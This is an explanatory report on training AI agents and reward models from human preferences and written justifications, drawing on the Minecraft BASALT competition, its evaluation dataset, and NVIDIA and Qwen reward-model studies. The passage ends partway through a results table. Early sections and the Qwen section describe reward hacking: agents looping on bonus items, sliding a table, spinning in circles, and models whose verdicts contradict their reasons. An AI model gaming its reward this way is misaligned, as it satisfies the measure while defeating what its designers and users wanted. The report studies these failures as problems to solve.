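# Using human evaluators' written reasons to train AI agents on tasks without a clear measure of success

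## What is a fuzzy task, and what does a bare preference leave out?

A fuzzy task is one whose success people can judge but nobody can easily define in a formula or program, such as building a house in the style of a village or writing a good summary of an article. These tasks are awkward for reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that were rewarded more, because someone has to supply the number. Researchers usually handle this by showing human evaluators the work of two agents and asking which did better. Each answer is called a preference. Some researchers also ask evaluators to write down the reasons for their choice, which is called a justification. The standard training method doesn't use justifications, and whether agents would learn better if it did is an open question.

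### A waterfall and a picture of it

The MineRL BASALT competition, held in 2021 and 2022, set four fuzzy tasks in Minecraft, a video game about digging and building in a world made of blocks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, picked tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. In the 2022 version of the waterfall task, described by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, the agent starts in the mountains with a water bucket, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel. It has five minutes to "build a beautiful waterfall", move to a good spot and take a scenic picture. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent presses the Escape key to end the attempt, and whatever is on the screen at that moment counts as the picture.

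It is easy enough to check whether an agent has made a waterfall, but hard to write a reward for making a beautiful one. If the reward gives a point for water flowing off a ledge, the agent can empty its bucket over the nearest bump and stop. If it adds points for height, the tallest cliff scores best, however ugly the result. If it adds points for the share of the final frame that shows water, the best-scoring picture is a screen of solid blue, taken from right up against the fall.

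Agents do exploit gaps like these. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game, which looped forever through bonus items and never finished the race. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) mentions two more cases, both in simulation. A robot meant to slide a block along a table slid the whole table, and a car rewarded for speed on the highway spun rapidly in circles. Shah and colleagues trace the problem to the training process, which treats the reward function as the complete definition of good behaviour in every situation, including those the designer never thought about. The designer meant it only as a rough indication of what they wanted, possibly flawed or incomplete.

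Easily computed proxies for quality have the same weakness. In *BEDD*, a published dataset of Minecraft play and evaluations, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) count right mouse clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a player placed. They recommend such counts for monitoring an agent during training but warn against optimising them directly. An agent can increase its click count without building anything.

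### How evaluators' choices train an agent

People who can't define a good waterfall can still recognise one, so they can compare attempts and say which they prefer without having to perform the task themselves. They could instead demonstrate the task, but demonstrations can be hard to give (steering every joint of a robot arm, for example) and don't always match what people want. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people do not want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they themselves drive.

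Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that later work builds on. Evaluators could in principle hand out the reward themselves, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and nobody can afford to watch it all. So the evaluators judge a small sample, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments and scores the rest. Three processes run side by side:

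1. The policy, the part of the agent that chooses its next action, acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt.
2. The system picks pairs of segments, short pieces of these trajectories, and shows them to an evaluator as video clips. The evaluator picks one, calls them equal, or reports that they cannot be compared, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
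3. A reward model, which assigns a score to behaviour, adjusts its scores to fit all the preferences so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards higher scores, and the new behaviour supplies new pairs.

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $R(A)$ for the total score of segment $A$, the sum of the scores of its individual steps. The probability that an evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

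$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If it is 0, the probability is 0.5. If $A$ scores 1.1 more than $B$, then $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33 and the probability is $1/1.33$, or about 0.75. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

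To fit the scores, the training process minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the evaluator in fact chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left[\, \mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the evaluator chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and 0.5 for a draw. For the pair with a score difference of 1.1, the loss is $-\log 0.75$, about 0.29 (with natural logarithms), if the evaluator chose $A$. If they chose $B$, it is $-\log 0.25$, about 1.39, and the next update narrows or reverses the gap. For a draw, the loss is about 0.84, and the update moves the two scores closer together. Christiano and colleagues also assume that evaluators answer at random a tenth of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing $A$ from 0.75 to about 0.73.

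The loss function has no term for waterfalls, beauty or camera angles, so the reward model can learn about them only from the pattern of wins, losses and draws.

### How little one choice carries

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) notes. Allowing draws adds a third possible answer and raises the maximum to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. In their retrospective on the 2022 competition, Milani and colleagues report 210 draws in 682 comparisons for the Waterfall task. If left and right won equally often among the rest, each answer carried 1.58 bits on average, close to the maximum by this measure. The year before, about 80% of answers were draws, which limits the average to 0.92 bits.

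Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so an evaluator who compares two five-minute attempts watches 12,000 steps. The reward model has to score every step, but the preference constrains only the difference between the two attempts' total scores. It doesn't show which moment decided the comparison. The left player may have lost by failing to climb a hill in the first minute or by facing the wrong way in the last second.

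Shorter clips make a preference more specific. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, so a preference at least applied to a particular second or two of behaviour. But no two-second clip shows whether an agent chose a good cliff, built a decent waterfall on it and then found the right place to stand. To judge a task like this, the evaluator probably has to see most of the attempt, and a single preference then covers everything they saw.

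A draw may mean that the two attempts are equally good or that the evaluator was not paying attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes this case mathematically and concludes that labels near 50–50 are compatible with both explanations, and that the labels alone are not enough to separate what people value from how closely they looked.

Collecting more comparisons helps only up to a point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited, including when the data are comparisons of trajectories. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the same constant to the score of every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length. The ambiguity is a problem when two reward functions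 give the same results on the comparisons an evaluator made but imply different next actions for the agent, which can easily happen when data are limited.

### One choice, two explanations

Suppose an evaluator watches attempts A and B and prefers A. A's waterfall is 15 blocks high and the final picture shows all of it. B's is 4 blocks high and the picture cuts off more than half. Now consider two simple reward functions. One cares only about height and gives 0.1 points per block. The other cares only about framing and gives 2 points times the share of the waterfall that is in the picture. (All the numbers here are invented. Scoring behaviour as a weighted sum of features is a common simplification in this field.)

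| Attempt | Height | Share in picture | Height reward | Framing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 blocks | 100% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 blocks | 45% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 14 blocks | 20% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 blocks | 100% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Both reward functions score A 1.1 higher than B, so both predict the evaluator's choice with probability 0.75 and have the same loss. So does any weighted average of the two. The fitting procedure therefore cannot distinguish among them, even though they would train very different agents. An agent trained on the height reward would look for the tallest cliff and end the attempt facing in any direction. An agent trained on the framing reward would accept a small trickle as long as all of it was in view. The two rewards give different predictions for attempts C and D, where the height reward gives C a 0.73 probability of being preferred and the framing reward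 gives it 0.17.

If the evaluator adds, "The left player's picture shows the whole waterfall, and the right player cut most of it off," a human reader will immediately think the preference was probably about framing.

How far the sentence should move a learning system depends on how reliably people name the feature that mattered to them. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) models a simpler case, in which the person picks the responsible feature from a list. In that model, people are more likely to name a feature the more it contributed to the difference in reward. With the model's reliability parameter at 1, an evaluator who cares about framing names it with probability 0.75, and an evaluator who cares about height names framing with probability 0.25. If the two explanations were equally likely to begin with, the preference for A leaves them equally likely,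 but an evaluator naming framing makes that explanation three times as likely as height. With a more reliable evaluator, for whom the parameter is 2, the odds are about nine to one.

Another comparison can also do this. If the same evaluator sees C and D and chooses D, the odds also move to about three to one for framing, so in this toy case the sentence gives roughly as much information as one well-chosen extra comparison. But for that comparison, an agent must have produced a tall waterfall with a bad picture and a short one with a good picture, the designer must have suspected that height and framing were getting mixed up, and the evaluator must watch another pair of videos. The evaluator can write the sentence after watching only the first pair, and can mention a quality that nobody thought to test.

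The same confusion occurs outside Minecraft. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chef who wants a mushroom that tastes good and a collector who wants one that looks exotic. On some pairs of mushrooms, they will make the same choice. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), a person compared two routes taken by a robot through a space with people in it. The person preferred the second and explained that the robot had no need to come so close to a group of people. The bare preference would have been just as compatible with a liking for the robot's speed or for a more direct path to its goal. This can lead to what Holk and colleagues call causal confusion, where the reward model assigns reward to something that merely accompanied the good behaviour, and the policy then pursues it.

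### What a justification could be used for

The proposal is to train the agent on both the evaluator's choice and the written reason for it, so that the agent gets some indication of what made the better attempt better. Milani and colleagues suggested this in general terms when they released the Minecraft dataset. They envisaged researchers training reward models on the comparisons and also processing the written justifications for a more nuanced understanding of what people want. They did not specify or test a method.

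People already collect written justifications for other purposes, but their success there is weak evidence that they would help train agents. The competition organisers used them to check whether evaluators had taken care. They required a written justification, read the answers by hand and threw out those with duplicated or irrelevant text, and they report that this helped a lot with removing low-quality work. A justification can pass this check by showing that somebody watched the videos, even if it explains little.

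A score can't explain a result to readers, such as a competitor who wants to know why their agent came ninth. Shah and colleagues planned to ask evaluators specific extra questions, such as which player chose the better location, but conceded that evaluators may also judge by implicit features that nobody asks about. Free text may reveal those features. Here, a person reads the comments and can ignore a silly remark or notice when two evaluators use different words for the same thing.

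To use written reasons in training, some procedure has to turn each sentence into a number or a target that changes the agent's behaviour, and it has to work for thousands of sentences of uneven quality. Each sentence also has to be right about why the evaluator made the choice. If someone prefers A because of the picture but writes that the waterfall was nice and tall, the justification still shows that they watched and reads well as an explanation, but an agent trained on it will look for taller cliffs.

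## What did the Minecraft evaluators write, and what was proposed?

In the 2022 BASALT competition, 65 paid evaluators judged 3,049 pairs of Minecraft videos and wrote a few lines explaining each choice. The organisers collected these judgments and reasons to run the competition. They suggested training agents on the reasons only later, when they released the material as a dataset.

### Four tasks and two competitions

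BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) has organisers who wanted to test methods for learning from people and thought the usual test environments did this badly. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, point out that in many Atari games an agent gets stuck or dies if it does anything other than play properly. An agent driven only by curiosity, with no reward, can therefore score highly. A method for learning from people can look good in these games without having learned anything from them. Minecraft doesn't push players towards any one goal, so an agent has to get the goal from somewhere else.

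The organisers set four tasks. In FindCave, the agent has three minutes to find a natural cave and end the attempt inside it. It may not dig down from the surface. In MakeWaterfall, the agent must build a waterfall and take a picture of it. In CreateVillageAnimalPen, it has five minutes to fence in a pen beside a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of a single kind, without harming the village. In BuildVillageHouse, it has twelve minutes to build a new house in the style of the village and then turn around slowly so that viewers can see the walls and roof. The organisers told competitors that they preferred slight deviations from the neighbouring houses to an exact copy, a preference that is hard to express in code.

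About 300 people registered for the first competition, in 2021, and ten teams entered agents for every task. Hired contractors compared thousands of pairs of videos. The organisers turned the results into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that resembles Elo but also estimates how uncertain each rating is. Competitors could use any method, and none of the top teams asked people for feedback during training.

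*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how one of those teams, NotYourRL, which came third, ran short of time and generated its preferences by rule. The team ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. Its reward model learned to predict the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but the agent trained on it didn't visibly improve, and the team left it out of the final entry. This may be because the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart without knowing much about the task. A reward model can therefore predict preferences accurately without improving the agent trained on it, so evidence that written reasons made a reward model more accurate wouldn't be enough to show that they helped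 the agent.

In 2022, teams could start from a model that OpenAI had already trained on Minecraft play, so their agents could already walk around. The winning team, GoUp, combined image detectors with hand-written scripts, including fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. Its average rating was 0.73, on a scale where two human experts got 2.17 and 2.43 and an agent that pressed keys at random got −1.35. The team KAIROS learned from people's preferences between videos, using a Bradley–Terry reward model alongside demonstrations. It got −0.36, about the same as the −0.32 of the organisers' baseline, which only imitated demonstrations. The two methods differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about whether preferences help. But no team showed that bare preferences were enough to do well on these tasks.

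### The form and the people who filled it in

Evaluators in 2022 saw two videos side by side, both from the same starting point in the same world. Direct questions below the videos covered what each player had achieved, with a box to tick for each player. The waterfall form had two questions, on whether the player created a waterfall and whether the player ended the video looking at it. The animal pen form had six, covering the fence, the gate, the number and kind of animals, the pen's position next to a house and any harm to the village.

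Evaluators next answered four to seven comparative questions, such as which player chose the better location or seemed more human-like. They could answer left, right, draw or not applicable. They then chose the better player overall and justified the choice in at least 100 characters. Milani and colleagues count 27,905 comparisons, with each question counted separately.

Just before they started writing, evaluators considered specific questions about location, building blocks and human-likeness, which the organisers had introduced as something that "may help you decide". Some of what they wrote probably comes from this checklist rather than from what they would have noticed on their own, which matters for anyone who wants to train on the text.

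The waterfall form also had an outdated task description. It told evaluators that players took the picture by throwing a snowball, as in 2021, but the 2022 agents were supposed to press Escape. An evaluator who expected a snowball may have marked down a good attempt and given an honest reason that was wrong about the task.

The organisers recruited evaluators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. They admitted only workers who had completed at least 10,000 jobs and had 99% of their work accepted by clients. Applicants also had to get at least 65% of the boxes right on a multiple-choice quiz about Minecraft, which included questions such as which creatures can hurt a player.

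The organisers paid evaluators $3.75 per comparison, expecting each to take 15 minutes. Comparisons took about five minutes on average, so the pay came to roughly $44 an hour. The whole collection cost $14,849, or about $4.87 for each comparison the organisers kept. That is cheap if the justifications prove useful, since they came with preferences the organisers needed anyway.

Comparisons of houses took a little over six minutes on average, although an attempt at building a house can last 12 minutes. Many agents may have stopped early, and an evaluator doesn't need long to see that a player is standing still, but some justifications may be based on only part of the footage.

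### Catching careless workers

The organisers read the justifications for signs of careless work and removed 417 of 3,466 answers, about 12%. Milani and colleagues found the justifications useful enough to recommend the same arrangement for future competitions. They don't report how many careless answers they missed, or how many they could have caught without the justifications, for example by looking for workers who always ticked the same boxes.

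Draws fell from 80% of answers in the first competition to between 28% and 44% in the second, depending on the task. More careful evaluators could explain this, but so could the organisers' switch from contractors to Mechanical Turk, or improvements in the agents that may have made them easier to tell apart.

The public release contains all the responses and an anonymised list of the workers whose answers fell below the organisers' standards, so other researchers can read the rejected answers and decide whether they agree.

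### What the justifications contain

The evaluators wrote 114,070 words, or about 37 per comparison. Milani and colleagues analysed only the length and sentiment of the justifications, using a text-analysis program to classify the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative.

| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Average words | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 28% | 38.7 | 80% | 7% | 14% |
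| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 31% | 38.8 | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 44% | 35.9 | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 44% | 36.8 | 63% | 10% | 28% |

(Anyone who looks up the sentiment figures should use the paper's appendix. The main text has the neutral and negative shares for FindCave the wrong way round, and likewise for every agent. Only the appendix's order reproduces the test result that the authors report for FindCave against MakeWaterfall.)

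Evaluators wrote most positively about finding caves and least positively about animal pens, which roughly follows how hard the tasks are. Sentiment is much less informative about the agents. Milani and colleagues looked at 394 comparisons among six players: two human experts, the top two teams, the baseline and an agent that presses keys at random. When a human expert was in the pair, 92% of the justifications were positive, compared with 74% for GoUp, the competition's winner, and 63% for the random agent. The difference between GoUp and the random agent isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

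This is to be expected, because a justification often praises one player and criticises the other, and a single label for the whole text mixes the two. Length doesn't help much either, averaging 35 words when the random agent was in the pair and 39 for the better of the two humans. Neither measure shows how often evaluators mentioned beauty or location, or whether their reasons agreed with the boxes they had ticked.

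Milani and colleagues also print four justifications, one drawn at random for each task. The FindCave evaluator wrote that "they explored a lot" and "seemed to go to more new places than before", and added that the left player went AFK (away from the keyboard, so no longer moving). "They" is presumably the right player, but a program would have to infer that from the remark about the left player. "Than before" is harder to interpret. The evaluator may have been thinking of a video from an earlier pair, which would be unavailable to a model that receives only these two videos.

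The evaluator of the waterfall pair wrote that the left player "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain", while the right player "didn't finish the tasks" but seemed to know how to get around. This explanation shows that the right player won without completing the task, which the preference alone does not. A reward model trained only on the preference might reward anything in the right player's video, including a half-finished waterfall or a poor picture. With the explanation, it could in principle reward only the navigation.

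For the animal pen, the evaluator wrote that the left player "completed all the requirements" while the right player "did nothing" and behaved like a bot. This comment is clear but adds very little to the six tick boxes on the same form, which already record more precisely which requirements each player met.

In the house example, the evaluator judged the player on the right better overall because it managed to build a house, but wrote that it "failed to use the appropriate type of block". A training method that treats every remark as a reason for the choice would count using the wrong blocks as a strength. The evaluator's phrase is also very close to a question on the form about "using the appropriate type of blocks". One example can't show how often evaluators repeated the form's wording, but this would be easy to count in the full dataset.

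None of the four evaluators noted when the things they described happened. An attempt to build the house can last up to 14,400 steps, so a remark about the wrong blocks might apply to a few steps or to several thousand.

Justifications might be most useful for draws, which make up 1,135 of the 3,049 comparisons. When two attempts draw, standard training pulls their scores together but doesn't raise or lower the pair, whether both players built attractive houses or both got stuck in a ditch. An evaluator who writes down which of these happened adds information that a choice of left, right or draw can't convey.

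### The proposal

The suggestion to use the justifications in training appears in the datasheet, an appendix of answers to standard questions about the dataset's purpose, contents and upkeep. Milani and colleagues write there that they expect people to use the evaluations to develop reward models that fit human preferences better. They say that training on the pairwise comparisons "may reveal the latent structure of human preferences over the task space", and they expect a finer picture of those preferences to form as more of the material from the specific questions and the "long-form justification" is "processed and understood". They write that this training regime "would promote the development of more intuitive and human-aligned algorithms".

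The passage leaves open who or what does the processing. Perhaps a researcher reads the texts, learns that evaluators care about matching roofs, say, and designs a better reward model by hand. Or perhaps the text itself goes into training and changes the reward model's scores. "This training regime" suggests the latter, but the authors don't specify how the text would enter the model or what the model should predict from it. ("Long-form" is also a generous description of texts that average 37 words.)

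They also thought that preferences learned in Minecraft might be a useful starting point for reward models in other domains, for instance if people prefer agents that work in an orderly, stepwise way. They wanted researchers to train models that predict which of two agents a person would prefer, so that developers could get quick feedback during development and keep human evaluators for the final judgment.

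No experiment in the paper trains anything on the evaluations. Its example code trains an agent by behavioural cloning, or copying recorded actions, using a separate part of the dataset that contains 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks. The analysis of the evaluations covers the agents' ratings, the answers to the specific questions, and the length and sentiment of the text.

### Obstacles to reusing the text

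The justifications are about agents from 2022. Seventeen players took part: thirteen teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and two human experts who also co-wrote the paper. If the printed examples are typical, many evaluators were choosing between a player that got stuck and one that didn't. Their reasons would help train an agent that can't yet climb a hill, but would be much less useful for teaching a competent builder what makes a waterfall beautiful.

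The data are also less varied than one might expect from 3,049 comparisons. The organisers ran the agents in ten or eleven fixed worlds per task. If every player recorded one attempt in each world, there are at most 748 videos, and each appears in eight or more comparisons on average. A reward model could do well on such data by learning to recognise particular videos.

The organisers used the TrueSkill ratings to pick pairs of videos whose result would most reduce uncertainty about the ranking. This saves money in a competition, but it probably favours contests between players of similar or unknown strength. The share of draws and the kinds of reasons people gave might be different if the pairs had been chosen at random.

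About ten of the 65 evaluators contributed more than 100 answers each, although nobody contributed more than about a tenth of the total. A model trained on the text would pick up the habits of those ten especially. The organisers collected no demographic information, so nobody can check whether preferences about village houses vary with age, country or experience of the game. The task descriptions were only in English, and Milani and colleagues suggest adding other languages to find out how language and culture affect people's feedback.

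The instructions told workers that their answers would rank the competition entries and appear in the final report, and that the organisers might share them publicly to support research. The instructions didn't mention training an AI agent on the text. The dataset's licence permits almost any use, so the legal question is less of a problem than what the workers chose to write. They were explaining a result to the organisers. If they had known that an agent would learn from the text, they might have noted when the mistake happened or what the losing player should have done instead.

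### Later work on the same tasks

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no paper that trains a reward model or an agent on these justifications. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so such work may exist elsewhere. Researchers do use the recordings of people doing the tasks. The most recent results come from *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, in which Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Mirror.

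Mirror combines two models. A video model, trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft and then on the BASALT demonstrations, generates a short clip of what a competent player would see next. A second model infers which keys and mouse movements would produce that clip. It starts with no information about the controls and learns them from how its own actions change the screen. After five hours of play, Mirror outperformed every earlier learned agent in the comparison on two of the four tasks.

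| Task | Mirror | Best earlier learned agent | GoUp (scripts) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Each task had only eleven test worlds, so 82% means nine caves found and 36% means four waterfalls. A version of Mirror that also learned from recorded human actions succeeded in one more world on each task. The comparison covers only agents built for Minecraft, so it doesn't show what a general-purpose model could do with the same keyboard and mouse.

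These percentages also leave out the fuzzy part of the tasks because, for fairness, Ryu and colleagues replaced human judgment with objective criteria. A waterfall counts as a success if the player places the water and has the waterfall in view at the end, regardless of how it looks. Mirror also doesn't have to decide when to take the picture, because reaching the time limit counts as pressing Escape.

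GoUp's results show how much such a criterion can miss. Its scripts succeed at the house task in 91% of the test worlds, close to the human rate. But when people compared the houses in 2022, GoUp's rating was 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the human experts. GoUp also often created a waterfall, but evaluators marked it down for its choice of location and the quality of its picture. Written reasons might help an agent improve in these respects, but a pass-or-fail test would not measure the improvement.

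Automated judges could measure quality more cheaply. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, built one for a collection of 3,452 Minecraft tasks. In the version published in 2025, the language model GPT-4o first writes scoring criteria for a task, then looks at frames from a video of the attempt and scores the agent on several dimensions, including task progress and creativity. *MCU* reports 91.5% agreement with human ratings, at about an eighth of the cost of human labelling. Asking GPT-4o for scores without the criteria worked less well.

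GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well be better judges. But Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on their own collection, not in the BASALT competition, and the judge may have given similar scores to the human evaluators for different reasons. Researchers could check both a judge's choices and its reasons against the BASALT evaluations, which contain a human choice and explanation for each pair of videos.

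## Does a reward model judge better when it learns from human justifications?

Researchers have mostly tested this on answers written by language models, and two of the most direct tests had opposite results. In 2024, a reward model became less accurate when it learned from human justifications to write its own before each verdict. In 2026, another became more accurate when it was rewarded partly for raising the same points as human evaluators. In both studies, evaluators compared two answers to the same prompt, so neither study involved an agent acting in an environment.

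Both studies used generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers, write out their reasons and then name the better answer, instead of giving each answer a score. Human justifications are also written reasons, so researchers can train the model to imitate them or check the model's own reasons against them.

### Copying the justification

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) published what they believed was the first open general-purpose dataset with human-written justifications for preferences. For each pair of answers, three to five annotators supplied by Scale AI chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice. They could mark both answers invalid but could not call a tie.

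The annotators often disagreed. The NVIDIA team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement started at 0.489. The team then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training. This procedure removes disagreement by design, so the final figure mainly shows that the remaining labels are consistent. It also removes pairs without a clear preference, where a written reason might have added the most.

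The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model, as a "Pairwise Justifier". They gave it a prompt and two answers, asked which was better, and trained it to predict each word of an annotator's explanation followed by a sentence naming the better answer. For comparison, they trained the same model to output only the winner's number, and trained Bradley–Terry models on the same preferences. They tested all of them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, each with a correct choice.

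| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Winner's number only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

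The scaled Bradley–Terry model is trained by multiplying the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, so a clear preference changes the model more than a slight one. Two further versions reached 93.7 and 94.1, but they started from a model already trained on separate helpfulness ratings, so they were trained on more information than the Pairwise Justifier.

Training on both justifications and verdicts improved the untrained model by about four points, but training on verdicts alone improved it by six. Most of the difference comes from the Reasoning category, which covers maths and code, where the model trained with justifications scored six points lower than the one trained without them. On Chat-Hard, where the model has to tell a great general answer from a good one, it scored two points higher. Wang and colleagues consider Chat-Hard the closest match to their training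 data, and suspect that reasoning learned from general answers carries over badly to maths and code. So the justifications may have helped the model judge answers like those it was trained on. The two-point gain could also be chance, because the paper gives a single score for each model, without error estimates.

Comparing the model trained on justifications with the Bradley–Terry models overstates how much the justifications hurt. The regular Bradley–Terry model scored 1.5 points higher than the model that outputs only a number, though both learned only from which answer won, so human text doesn't explain that part of the gap. Adding the justifications lowered the score by another 1.9 points.

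Two ablations (repeat runs with one ingredient missing) lowered the overall score from 88.1. With one justification per pair instead of up to three, it fell to 86.1, and the Chat-Hard score fell from 82.2 to 71.7. The authors think that several explanations of the same verdict show the model more ways to reach it, but they also give it more text to train on. Without extra copies of each pair in which the two answers swap places, the overall score was 86.8.

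The authors offer two possible explanations for the main result. Choosing between two answers in writing may be harder than scoring each one separately, because the model has to judge both and then compare them. A model trained only on the verdicts may also learn what makes one answer better more effectively than it would from people's written reasons. The authors caution that they had only about 6,600 free-form examples, and that a larger or more structured dataset might lead to a different conclusion.

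### Splitting a justification into points

The following year, the NVIDIA team collected a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, who explained each choice in 10 to 50 words. It includes coding questions, which the earlier dataset had left out, and questions in 13 languages other than English. Annotators for the science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for the coding questions needed work experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

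A team at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used these justifications in a different way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke them into atomic reasons, each a single point that someone could check. In one of their examples, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100 characters. The human evaluators preferred answer B, and their comments come down to four points:

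1. A never mentions the name "Tips".
2. A uses hashtags, which don't belong in these advertisements.
3. A goes over the character limit.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, so a test that scores only the verdict would give both full marks. But o3's justification included three of the four points, while o3-mini's included none of them and instead cited B's emoji, its clear labels and a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters.

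To count such matches automatically, the Qwen team built MetaJudge, which asks a language model to compare the two lists of reasons. It gives each possible match a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 (the point is missing or too vague) and 1 (the same point with the same evidence). Each reason on either list can take part in only one match, so a model can't get credit for all four points with a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions". MetaJudge uses the set of matches $\pi$ with the highest total:

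$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the model recovers. With $N$ pairs of answers and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ human reasons for pair $k$, it is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

The best of the 19 models the team tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Newer models may do better. The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing the language model that does the matching hardly changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on a separate set of creative-writing examples with different annotators.

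However, GPT-5 first edits the human reasons heavily and splits them into lists. It is instructed to keep only specific problems, remove praise and subjective remarks, and fill in missing details from the answers. In one case, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. An evaluator wrote that Hurd's first name was really Douglas, which identifies the minister the user probably meant. GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous because it didn't criticise either answer. The researchers checked 93 cases by hand and found that the lists faithfully reflected what people had written, but an accurate list can still omit something useful.

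### Rewarding the matched points

The Qwen team then used the human reasons to train generative reward models. During training, the model lists its reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. The reward for the reasons is their average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. At each position $k$ where the model's reason matches a human one, take the share of reasons up to that point that match, written $P@k$. Add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons:

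$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k\,\text{matched}} P@k$$

Suppose people gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the model's reasons that match so far is 1 at position 1 and 2/3 at position 3, so the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the matches came at positions 4 and 5 instead, the reward would be $(1/4 + 2/5)/4$, or about 0.16.

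The final reward equals this number if the verdict agrees with the human choice and 0 if it doesn't. A right verdict with no matching reasons also gets 0. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgments of the same pair, and those with above-average reward become more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict and every verdict in the group is right, all the judgments earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that pair. Rewarding the reasons as well can still give a careful judgment a higher reward than one that reached the right verdict by luck.

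The team compared this with otherwise identical training that rewarded only the verdict. They used RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle differences and avoid favouring attractive formatting, and JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
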